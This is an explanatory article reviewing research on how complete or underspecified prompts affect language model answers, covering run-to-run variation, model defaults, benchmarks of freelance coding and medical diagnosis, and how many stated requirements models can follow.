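# How complete problem statements affect the answers of language models

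## What a complete problem statement is and what models do without one

A language model is a program that writes text in small pieces, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Its developers train it on a vast collection of writing and then, in a stage called post-training, on examples and ratings of good answers. The user supplies a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including any standing instructions and any documents, code or facts given as context. The problem statement is the part of the prompt that sets out what the user wants, under which conditions, and what counts as done. A requirement is a condition that someone could check an answer against. For example, "Summarise this report" contains one requirement, while "Summarise this report in under 200 words, for a reader who has not seen last year's, with every figure in euros" contains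 four.

A problem statement is complete when a competent stranger, with no other information, could use it to tell a right answer from a wrong one. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt as a specification for delegated work and lists eight things it may need to specify: the goal, the context, the input material, the constraints, the role the model should take, the output format, the criteria for checking the result, and the point at which a human steps in. Few prompts need all eight, and what a complete statement must include depends on the task.

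### Why one prompt gives many answers

Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains how a setting called temperature controls this choice. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same answer to the same prompt, but at higher temperatures its answers can differ.

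In practice, a model does not always give the same answer even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab examines this problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, according to *GYROval* (2026). The completions differed because of how the computers group requests into batches. With software that removes the effect of the batch, all 1,000 completions matched, but commercial services do not generally guarantee this.

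Run-to-run variation is the difference between answers to the same prompt, and much of it is harmless. In each experiment in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code, all of them correct, which differed in variable names, comments and layout. Wording is the least stable part of an answer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that two small, older models gave a new text on almost every run at a temperature of 0.7. Differences in what an answer does are more important, and they can be a sign that the prompt is incomplete.

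### Gaps, double meanings and defaults

A prompt is underspecified when it omits a requirement that matters, so that several incompatible answers all fit it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a developer who builds a travel adviser on top of a model. The developer's prompt sets a friendly tone and forbids bookings but doesn't mention visas. When a user asks for a week in China in July, an itinerary fits the prompt with or without a reminder about entry rules, but the reminder could keep the traveller from trouble at the border.

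A prompt is ambiguous when its wording can be read in two or more ways. In the stock linguistics example "I saw a man with a telescope," either person may have the telescope. Some researchers count ambiguity as a form of underspecification, but an ambiguous prompt needs clearer wording, whereas a prompt with missing information needs that information added. Missing information is also harder to spot because, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out, nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing, while the competing readings of an ambiguous request are there to be found.

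A human assistant who noticed either fault might ask the user about it. A model usually fills the gap with a default, which is whatever it does when the prompt leaves a point open. Loweimi and colleagues observe that these defaults are often reasonable but are still the model's choices, not the user's. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, asked Meta's Llama 3.3 "When did we become a unified country?" The model took "we" to mean the United States, so its answer was no use to anyone from elsewhere.

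Newer systems that work more independently do much the same. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined research agents, which look up material over many steps before they write an answer. When questions were incomplete, the agents most often gave no sign, in their reasoning or their answers, that anything was missing. When they did acknowledge a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. Defaults can be right, and in one test by Yang and colleagues, models met about 41% of unstated requirements almost every time.

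A model can fill a gap in a prompt the same way on every run, so comparing runs may not reveal the gap. Several research methods depend on such variation. They sample several programs from one prompt, run them, and treat disagreement as a sign that the prompt is incomplete. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption on sets of programming tasks. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the task's tests accepted only the largest whole number.

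The researchers used versions of 378 short Python tasks that were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and sampled ten programs for each version from each of three models. Depending on the model and the fault, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks. They were identical and wrong on 23% to 55% of the tasks, compared with roughly one task in ten with the original wording. Disagreement between runs rose on average when the prompt had a fault, so it is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the prompt was complete.

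The faults behind these figures were artificial, and the three models are no longer current. No interpretation of a contradictory task can satisfy all of it. Models can also write the same wrong program because a problem is hard. On a set of competition problems, the models agreed on a wrong solution in 18% to 32% of cases with the original wording, and vaguer wording barely changed that.

### Where the idea of a complete statement comes from

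Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Requirements engineering is the discipline of working out and writing down what a system must do, so that the people who build it and the people who pay for it understand it the same way. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, defines a requirement as unambiguous if every intended reader can interpret it in only one way. A requirement is complete if it describes the needed capability, conditions and constraints well enough to satisfy the need behind it, and verifiable if someone can show, to the satisfaction of whoever approves the work, that the result meets it. A set of requirements is complete if it can stand alone. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), also treats single requirements and sets of them in separate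 clauses.

A complete problem statement need not be long. INCOSE also asks that each requirement be necessary and that writers specify how to build the system only when they have a reason to.

The handbook *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) describes "unconscious disambiguation", in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind and never learns that there were others. Two programmers can then write parts of one system on conflicting assumptions, each sure of having followed the specification. According to the handbook, an error that takes one unit of work to fix while the specification is being written takes about 10 during coding and about 200 after release. The problem is worse when nobody can question the author, and a will is the extreme case because its author is dead when it is carried out.

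In ordinary conversation, people do the opposite and leave out what they expect the listener to infer. This habit follows from two rules that Grice (1975) proposed in *Logic and Conversation*: speakers give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. For example, someone helping to mend a car who is asked for four screws should hand over four, not two or six.

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, gave this habit a mathematical justification. Write H[M] for a listener's uncertainty about which meaning M the speaker intends, and H[M|C] for the uncertainty that remains once the listener knows the context C. Whenever the context carries any information about the meaning,

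H[M] > H[M|C],

so an efficient speaker supplies only the smaller amount and lets the situation do the rest. Suppose a request could mean any of eight equally likely things, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowledge of the project cuts the eight to two, or 1 bit, and a single yes-or-no detail settles the matter for a colleague. A stranger who gets the same request with the same detail can still face four possibilities.

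Piantadosi and colleagues state that the proof requires speaker and listener to have similar knowledge of language and the world, and the same ability to use the context. Models often don't meet this condition. Huang notes that a model may have the date, a rough location and some earlier chats, but has at best limited access to the background that two people in conversation share. A message that is efficient between colleagues can therefore be underspecified when one of them sends it to a model.

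### What a statement does to the range of answers

Richter and Papadakis describe the mechanism in terms of sets. A task description *d* admits a set of programs, I(*d*) = {P₁, P₂, …}, which includes the one the user wants. Each added requirement removes the programs that violate it. With a complete statement, the remaining programs differ only in ways the user does not care about. An underspecified statement leaves programs that differ in ways that matter, and nothing in the prompt indicates which one is right.

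When a prompt leaves a point open, a model tends towards what was common in its training text and what earned good ratings in post-training. Yang and colleagues found that models often open with a short summary or avoid special characters without being told to, and suggest that post-training built in these widely shared preferences. Such defaults can therefore change when the model changes. With the later of two 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompts that did not specify whether the text should be easy to skim were 48% less likely to produce skimmable text than with the earlier version.

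Several small gaps in a problem statement can make it unlikely that a model fills them all correctly. Suppose a statement leaves ten points open and the model guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the user settles five of the ten and the model follows those five, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

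| Points left open | 80% right on each | 90% right on each | 95% right on each | 99% right on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Treating the points as independent is a simplification. With ten points at 90% each, the share of answers that get all ten right could be as high as 90%, if all the mistakes fall in the same answers, or as low as zero, if each point's mistakes fall in a different tenth of the answers. Real mistakes probably cluster to some degree. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* notes that an early assumption in a conversation affects every later turn, so one wrong guess about who the user is can spoil several points together. Clustering leaves more answers with no mistakes and more mistakes, on average, in the rest.

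The 35% is better understood as an average over many different tasks. A model often settles an open point the same way on every run, so a user who runs one prompt a hundred times may get nearly all right answers or nearly all wrong ones, rather than 35 right ones.

### How researchers measure the effect

Most experiments on the subject keep the task and the standard for a correct answer fixed, and vary only how much of the task the prompt conveys. They usually start from a complete statement and remove information or make it less specific. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for agents, uses a language model to delete a piece of information, replace it with something vague such as "the file", or replace it with a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". The study instructs the model to create gaps where a wrong assumption would make the task fail. This design therefore measures the effect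 of important omissions, which is likely to be larger than the effect of an average omission.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) instead starts with incomplete questions and has a model rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own, without answering it or changing its scope. The gaps are then closer to those people really leave, but the rewriting model may add a hint along with the missing context.

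To compare the same requirement stated and unstated, Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks. They wrote prompts that each included ten of them, rotating the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. *AM-Bench* (2026) also varies the kind of information: it either removes the goal, the context or a constraint or makes it ambiguous, and compares each version with the full statement.

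Answers are easiest to score when they are a single letter in a multiple-choice test or a program that can be run against tests. For open-ended text, Yang and colleagues built a separate checker for each requirement, either a short script or another language model. They found that the language-model checkers agreed with human judges 95.6% of the time on a sample.

The choice of score can hide the effect. When *AM-Bench* removed a constraint altogether, agents finished the task half a percentage point more often than with the full statement, but every finished run broke the constraint. A count of finished tasks alone would have shown no harm. Tests can also be stricter than the prompt. In the mixed-list case, a program that returns the largest number of any sort follows a fair reading of the request, but the tests mark it wrong. Such scores measure whether the model worked out what the user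 meant, which is what the user cares about, but they do not show that the model reasoned badly from the prompt.

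## How much missing information costs

Freelance software work allows a direct measurement of the effect of missing information, because a client's first request is usually incomplete and anyone can test the finished program. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each client had paid at least $4,000 in total. The model takes the freelancer's place as a coding agent, reading files, editing code and running commands over many steps until it stops on its own.

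### One hundred paid software jobs

The agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files. A second model, which has the complete requirements, plays the client and answers the agent's clarifying questions. A third model checks each answer before the agent sees it. When the agent has no more questions, it writes the software without further help. The researchers then run acceptance tests, which automatically check that the software meets the requirements. A job counts as delivered only if every test passes.

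To isolate the effect of information, the researchers ran two inexpensive models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash, on all 100 jobs under three conditions. The agent either had no contact with the client, questioned the client first, or had the complete requirements from the start. The supplied files were the same in every condition, and the complete requirements did not reveal the tests or a reference solution.

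| Model | Information | Jobs delivered | Requirements met | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Incomplete request | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Request plus questions | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Incomplete request | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Request plus questions | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
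| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

The clarification score measures how well the agent can explain what the client wants. In a separate run that starts from the same information, the agent answers 512 questions on the required behaviour, about five per job, and a judge model gives each answer full, half or no credit. The agent does not get these questions in the run where it writes the code, so they cannot serve as hints.

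Questioning the client raised the delivery rate by 43 percentage points for Luna (95% confidence interval 33 to 53) and by 34 for GLM-5.3 Flash (25 to 43). Complete requirements added another 26 points for Luna (14 to 37) and 32 for GLM-5.3 Flash (20 to 43). Questioning therefore closed 62% of the gap between an incomplete request and a complete one for Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

Deliveries rise so steeply because a job fails if any one of its requirements is missed, and a job has about five. After questioning, Luna met 82.7% of requirements. If its misses had been independent, it would have delivered about 0.827⁵, or 39%, of the jobs. It delivered 49%, so its misses cluster somewhat in the same jobs. Even so, a gain of about ten points in requirements met raised deliveries by 26 points.

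Li and colleagues ran seven more models, but only in the condition with questions. Delivery rates ranged from 39% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 67% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and models with higher clarification scores generally delivered more. With complete requirements, Luna's delivery rate was 75%, at least as good as Astra's 67% when it had to ask (interval 58% to 76%). In the condition with questions, Astra cost $5.39 a job on average and Luna 10 cents. On these jobs, then, giving the cheap model complete requirements helped as much as replacing it with the strongest one. How much Astra would gain from complete requirements is unknown.

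The agents could ask as many rounds of questions as they wanted, but they stopped early. By then, the client had fully disclosed an average of 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Agents could work out some of the rest from the files. They did worse when they could keep asking while they wrote the code. Luna's deliveries fell from 49% to 26%, and those of GLM-5.3 Flash from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused assumptions they had already dropped with current requirements, but did not test this directly.

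### Knowing a requirement and failing to meet it

Even with complete requirements, Luna failed a quarter of the jobs and GLM-5.3 Flash failed 29%. Some of these failures had causes other than missing information. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, depending on which of the nine models was used, the agent explained the requirement correctly and then wrote code that failed.

In one job, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error when a customer's history arrived in the wrong format, and return empty results when the history was valid but empty. But its program began with an ordinary-looking line that converted whatever it received into a list, several steps before the rule applied. This turned an invalid empty record into a valid empty list, so the program returned empty results instead of an error.

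Conversely, a program can meet a requirement that the agent did not, and perhaps could not, state. In another job, a filter that matched no items had to return an empty list. Luna left this out of its explanation, but its program did it anyway because a sensible default covered the case.

Understanding still matters, as code passed its tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that an agent had explained correctly, but for 34% to 68% of those it had explained wrongly. Even when the client had stated a missing requirement in full, the agents got 3% to 6% of the explanations wrong and left another 2% to 15% incomplete.

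### Supplying one missing detail

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAmbig*, studied the effect of a single missing detail, though a client's request can lack dozens at once. They collected 660 descriptions of research methods, mostly in machine learning, each with one omission, ambiguity or contradiction that would leave a competent programmer unsure what to build. In 163 of them, people had run into the problem when trying to use or reproduce published work. In one of these, the phrase "activated parameters" had no clear definition, so nobody could tell how large to make the network used for comparison.

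The researchers gave 50 of the real cases to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it for specifications that someone could implement. Human raters, who did not know which version they were reading, judged 14% of the specifications ready to implement when the model had only the flawed description, and 98% when it also had the missing detail. Much of that gain is close to automatic, since the raters were looking for a detail that the model had been given in only one of the versions.

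The more informative test used 20 cases in which the researchers had removed the detail themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol turned both kinds of specification into code, and the researchers checked the code against criteria they had set in advance.

| Result | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 70% | 95% |
| Code passes all tests | 45% | 85% |
| Code implements the intended detail | 30% | 90% |

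Twenty cases is a small sample, but the differences are large. Without the detail, 14 of the 20 programs ran, but only 6 did what the method required. A user who checked only that the program ran would have accepted several that implemented a different method.

Missing information harms answers so much partly because the model rarely identifies what is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the gap in 16% of the 163 real cases, or 40.5% when it did not also have to classify the fault. When the researchers told it what the gap was, it proposed a suitable question or place to look in about 81% of cases, compared with 14% when it had to find the gap itself.

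### Medical cases

Medicine allows a similar comparison, because a case report has a known diagnosis and a doctor normally has to collect the facts. In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in two forms. In the complete form, the model got everything the patient could report and every documented test result. In the other form, it got one sentence with the patient's age, sex and complaint, then had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and order tests.

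All seven models were less accurate when they had to gather the facts by asking. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 84% on complete cases and from 22% to 54% on incomplete ones, and each model lost between 25 and 37 points. GPT-6 Luna ranked first on complete cases but third when it had to ask.

To separate gathering facts from reasoning about them, Ravenda and colleagues took the conversations of the best questioner, GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its diagnoses and had every model diagnose from the same transcripts. The score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 24% to 48%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 47% to 56%. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4, so the weaker models had failed largely because they lacked the facts. Even with these transcripts, every model scored 10 to 28 points lower than it did on complete cases, so the best questioner had also missed a good deal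 of information.

These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary practice. The journal publishes unusual cases, and a complete case can include a test result that nearly identifies the disease. The cases also go back to 1992, so some may have been in the models' training text, and a model might recognise a complete case more easily than a fragment of one. But smaller omissions also do harm. When *MedClarify* (2026) hid one kind of information at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory tests or imaging results, Llama 3.3 became less accurate on all three of the paper's sets of cases.

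Extra facts do not always help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, gave three general-purpose models the written findings from scans of 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease, then added the patient's complaint or history, and then laboratory results. None of the gains was statistically significant. For liver disease, accuracy rose from 64–68% to 72–76%, but with only 101 patients the study could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. No model improved for breast disease, and the results for lung disease were mixed.

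This is probably because a radiologist had already written down the most informative facts. A missing fact hurts accuracy when it would have distinguished between the answers that are still possible. If the scan has already narrowed them to one or two, symptoms that fit those answers add nothing.

### How much of the gain is better measurement

Scoring can be stricter than the prompt, as it was in the tests for the mixed-list task. When it is, a fuller prompt raises the score partly because it specifies which answer will be marked correct.

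Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a model to find underspecified questions in four standard test sets of factual questions, and it flagged 16% to 53% of the questions in each set. They then had models rewrite the flagged questions to include the missing information, while the expected answers stayed the same. Scores, based on word overlap with the expected answer, rose by 8 to 20 points in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.6 points lower on a set of quiz questions, which usually contain enough information already.

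The rewriting models could see the expected answers, so Huang and colleagues treat these gains as an upper bound. Some of the original "errors" were also reasonable answers. One question asked who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". Gemini answered Wagner, who wrote the music popularly called "Here Comes the Bride", and was marked wrong because the test set expected Mendelssohn. A clearer question raises the score here, but the first answer was already correct for anyone asking about Wagner's piece.

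Judges also need the missing information to evaluate answers to open-ended questions. For example, the quality of an answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends partly on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 1,881 such questions from benchmarks and wrote follow-up questions and answers that described a plausible asker. People and models then compared pairs of answers, with or without this context.

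With context, model judges agreed with each other 3 to 10 points more often, and human judges 3 to 5 points more often. Judges also cited style 5 to 7 points less often, and in some comparisons the winning model changed. The models were from 2024, but the difficulty does not depend on their ability, because without the context nobody had defined what made an answer better. A preference score for a vague prompt is therefore a poor measure of how much the missing details worsen the answer for a particular user.

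In coding, missing information can cause hidden tests to reject valid programs. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tests models on making changes to existing software. People added a list of requirements to each problem description and, where relevant, the names of the functions that the tests expect. With these additions, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. Without them, the figures fell to 8.4% and 8.2%.

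Deng and colleagues attribute this threefold difference to tests that expect a narrow range of solutions and so fail some correct ones, rather than to a better problem statement. One of their examples shows why it is hard to say how much of the difference the tests explain. The task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. One added requirement gives the exact name of a new function, and a correct program that used a different name would fail any test that used the given one. Another limits the use of Google Books to requests with two particular settings, a rule about the software's behaviour that no programmer could guess from the original description. The experiment removed both kinds of requirement together, so it cannot separate their effects.

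If other software will call a function, its name matters as much as anything else in the problem statement. If nothing else depends on the name, a test that requires it can fail code that the user would consider correct.

Li and colleagues took more care over this in their freelance jobs. They fixed in advance how the tests would call each program and told the agents to ask the client about it. For every job, they also confirmed that the tests passed a second correct program and rejected a faulty one. An agent with no access to the client could still have built sound software that the tests could not use, so part of the jump from 6% to 49% probably comes from how the software was measured. Measurement is unlikely to explain most of the jump, because Luna met more than a third of the individual requirements without asking anything, and its explanations of the client's wishes improved along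 with its code.

Luna scored 26 points higher with complete requirements than when it could only ask questions, and GLM-5.3 Flash scored 32 points higher. This difference is better evidence of the effect of missing information, because agents that could ask questions had a chance to learn how the tests would call their programs, and much of what they still lacked was the client's own rules. A later section covers audits that look directly for unfair tests.

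### The size of the task against the wording of the request

Studies of what predicts success across many tasks can also show how much the prompt matters. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analysed 45,769 tasks in which an agent running Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had to fix a problem in existing software. The agent made about five attempts at each task. It solved half the tasks on every attempt and a third on none.

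The researchers trained a statistical model to predict whether at least one attempt would succeed, using measurements of the correct code change, the surrounding software and the sentences of the prompt. They scored it by how often it ranked a solved task above an unsolved one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The score was 0.846 using the code change alone, 0.839 using the surrounding software alone and 0.599 using the prompt alone. Adding the prompt to the other two raised the score only from 0.861 to 0.863. The strongest predictors of failure were the number of lines the fix deleted, the number of separate places it changed and the distance between them.

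Al-Haque and Johnson measured grammatical features of the prompt, such as pronouns per sentence, chains of "and" and phrases that could attach to more than one word. They did not record whether the description left out a fact, so the result doesn't show that the prompt hardly matters. A short, grammatical request can omit the one rule that decides the outcome, which a tangled paragraph might include. They acknowledge that their features capture the conditions for ambiguity, which a reader can often resolve from context.

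The study also compares different tasks, each with a single description, while the experiments above change the description of the same task, so both results can hold. A scattered change in a large program is hard however well someone describes it, which fits the finding that at least a quarter of the freelance jobs failed even with complete requirements. The wording had the most influence on tasks of about average difficulty, where the outcome was uncertain. At least one feature of the prompt was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of these tasks, compared with 27% of the easiest tasks and 7% of the hardest.

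Larger changes may also be harder partly because their descriptions leave out more information. A fix that touches ten places probably involves more decisions than a fix that touches one, so a description of the same length would leave more of them open. The study tested one agent and did not measure what each description omitted, so its results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from missing information.

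## Choosing which requirements to state

Even if missing information makes answers worse, a writer has to choose which requirements to state. Yang and colleagues tried stating all of them and found that models meet many requirements without being told, so stating those adds little. They also found that models start to miss stated requirements when a prompt contains a lot of them.

### What models do without being told

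The 60 requirements in the study cover three tasks: travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. Of the requirements, 21 came from developers' existing prompts. A language model proposed the rest, either by predicting what could go wrong or by looking for faults in smaller models' answers, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three annotators thought important. They then tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, with prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements.

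When a prompt left out a requirement, the share of answers that met it was 22.6 percentage points lower on average and 93.1 points lower in the worst case. In 41% of cases, the models met the requirement in more than 98% of answers even when it was unstated, so stating it could gain almost nothing. How often this happened depended on the kind of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Share that models met almost every time, unstated |
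|---|---|
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every answer | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Came from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Came from brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Came from faults in earlier answers | 21.5% |

A conditional requirement, such as a warning when the weather could rule out an activity, applies only to some requests. Models did badly on these requirements, but developers rarely wrote them down and mostly stated requirements that the models would have met anyway. Only 3 of the 21 requirements from existing prompts were conditional, compared with 21 of the other 39.

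Later models show the same weakness in code. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, removed rules from 49 short programming tasks and ran hidden tests to see whether models followed them anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed tests of the stated requirements 5.7% of the time and tests of the removed rules 15% to 43% of the time. In one task, the program had to swap upper and lower case, but reverse the text if it contained no letters. With the second rule removed, all five programs swapped the case, but none reversed text without letters. A programmer would not have guessed that rule either, so unusual requirements need to be stated.

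The same requirement can be redundant in one task and necessary in another. When Haing and colleagues asked for the distinct values in a list without saying that they should be in ascending order, every program that passed the stated test got the order wrong. When they left the same requirement out of a task asking for the prime factors of a number, every program got the order right, because the usual method finds the smallest factors first.

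Agents do not reliably meet unstated requirements, even when they could discover them by exploring. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests with unstated constraints that the agent could discover in its simulated surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of them.

Conditional requirements are also the easiest for a writer to overlook. People usually find gaps by reading a few answers and noticing faults, and Yang and colleagues worked out how many answers that takes. Let *r* be the share of requests to which the requirement applies, *v* the share of those in which the model violates it, and *n* the chance that the reader notices. The number of answers *N* that a writer has to read to find the gap with probability *p* is then

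N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r·v·n).

If a prompt omits a requirement that applies to one request in five, and the model violates it in half of those cases, a reader who notices every violation needs to read 29 answers for a 95% chance of finding the gap. Reading five answers gives a 41% chance. If the requirement applies to one request in twenty, the reader needs 119 answers for the same 95% chance. Thinking through the conditions in advance is usually quicker than reading that many answers.

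### How defaults change with the model

Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 to measure how often an update breaks a default. Results stayed stable or improved in most cases but got worse in 22.9%. After an update, results dropped by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. A repeat with health advice and lesson plans found the same pattern, with drops that large for 4.3% of unstated requirements and 2.3% of stated ones. These rates are low for any single requirement, but if a prompt relies on defaults for 20 requirements, each update will cause a drop that large in about one of them on average.

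Changes elsewhere in the prompt can also affect whether a model meets an unstated requirement by default. Among requirements that did not conflict with one another, the success rate of a stated requirement had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across prompts, compared with more than 7 points for an unstated one. Adding a line about tone may therefore change whether a model mentions safety when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

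Even when a prompt states the criteria, updating the model can make its answers worse. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of four model families the same prompts for grading how well a passage answers a search query. With a prompt that stated the grading criteria, GPT-4o mini agreed exactly with human graders in 55.8% of cases on one set of queries, while the newer GPT-5 mini agreed in 35.6%. Other updates raised overall agreement, but the newer versions still got some grades wrong that the older ones had got right. These losses were larger with a longer prompt built around a list of questions. Some newer versions interpreted the criteria too strictly or gave one of them too much weight.

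There is also no easy way to predict which answers a model update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined measures such as the model's confidence in its answer, and none worked across all tasks. Writers therefore have to test again with the new version.

### What happens as the list gets longer

To measure crowding, Yang and colleagues varied the number of stated requirements from 1 to 19. Answers met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one stated. With all 19 stated, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%, so GPT-4o missed about three requirements per answer and Llama about four.

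Some of the losses came from conflicts between requirements. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered the success rate of the other by more than 5 points. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow conflicted with asking for a description of how the code handles errors. Other requirements were met less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points when the other requirements were added.

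Even so, models met the average requirement more often when it was stated in a long list than when it was left out. In the health and lesson-planning tasks, they met 78.5% of requirements when the prompt stated 19 of them, and 59.5% of those that a prompt left out. The harm comes from adding requirements that models would meet just as often without being told.

GPT-4o's average fell by 13.7 points over 18 additions, or about 0.76 points for each. If the decline is steady, adding a nineteenth requirement lowers the success rate of each of the other 18 by about 0.76 points, or about 14 points in total. Stating it increases the number of requirements met only if its own success rate rises by more than that. A conditional requirement that the model usually misses can easily gain that much, unlike one it already meets 98% of the time. This rough calculation treats every requirement as equally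 important, so a writer who cares much more about visa reminders than about a cheerful tone should state the reminder even for a smaller gain.

### Searching for the best subset

Yang and colleagues also built an optimiser that automatically chooses which requirements to state. With 19 requirements, each either stated or left out, there are more than 500,000 possible prompts, too many to test. The optimiser tries up to nine, using the scores so far to pick a promising one to try next. A prompt's score is the average success rate of the answers over all the requirements, including those the prompt leaves out. Dropping a requirement therefore helps only if the model meets it anyway or if the others gain enough to make up for the loss.

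A different optimiser used the same scoring but had a model rewrite the whole prompt. The researchers ran both on Llama 3.3, starting from prompts with 19 requirements. The table gives the average success rate, with the prompt length in tokens in brackets.

| Task | All 19 stated | Best subset found | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% (342) | 77.3% (187) | 84.2% (337) |
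| Travel advice | 80.3% (299) | 81.0% (170) | 81.1% (281) |
| Product descriptions | 83.5% (303) | 92.2% (147) | 91.3% (220) |

Choosing a subset of the requirements raised the success rate by 3.8 points on average, but most of that gain came from product descriptions, and the gains on the other two tasks were small compared with the variation between prompts. There is stronger evidence that the optimiser cut more than 40% of the text without lowering the success rate. It dropped 77% of the format requirements, compared with 53% of all requirements, which fits the finding that models meet most format requirements without being told to.

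Rewriting the prompts gained 5.8 points on average. The rewritten prompts put the requirements in a more logical order and merged related ones, so some of the crowding came from poor organisation. Two optimisers that lacked a separate score for each requirement did worse, and both slightly lowered the success rate on travel advice.

The researchers also tried a real prompt, shared among users of the coding tool Cursor, with 25 rules for building websites. The subset optimiser removed 72% of its text, and the agent's success rate rose from 44.1% to 47.4%. Rewriting made the prompt longer and raised the rate to 53.5%. This is only one prompt, and the low rates suggest that the agent struggled with the rules in any form.

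### How many instructions current models follow

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones follow longer lists. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks for a business report containing every word on a list of up to 500. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the 500 words. Arize repeated the test on newer models (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*, 2026) and used longer lists, because 500 words no longer caused any errors. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000.

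Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, concluded that prompts can now be extremely detailed, but cautioned that including words is only one kind of instruction. Other kinds are much harder to follow. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 instructions drawn from 36 types, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a letter to avoid. GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but when given seven instructions, it met all of them less than half the time. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below half with three or fewer instructions.

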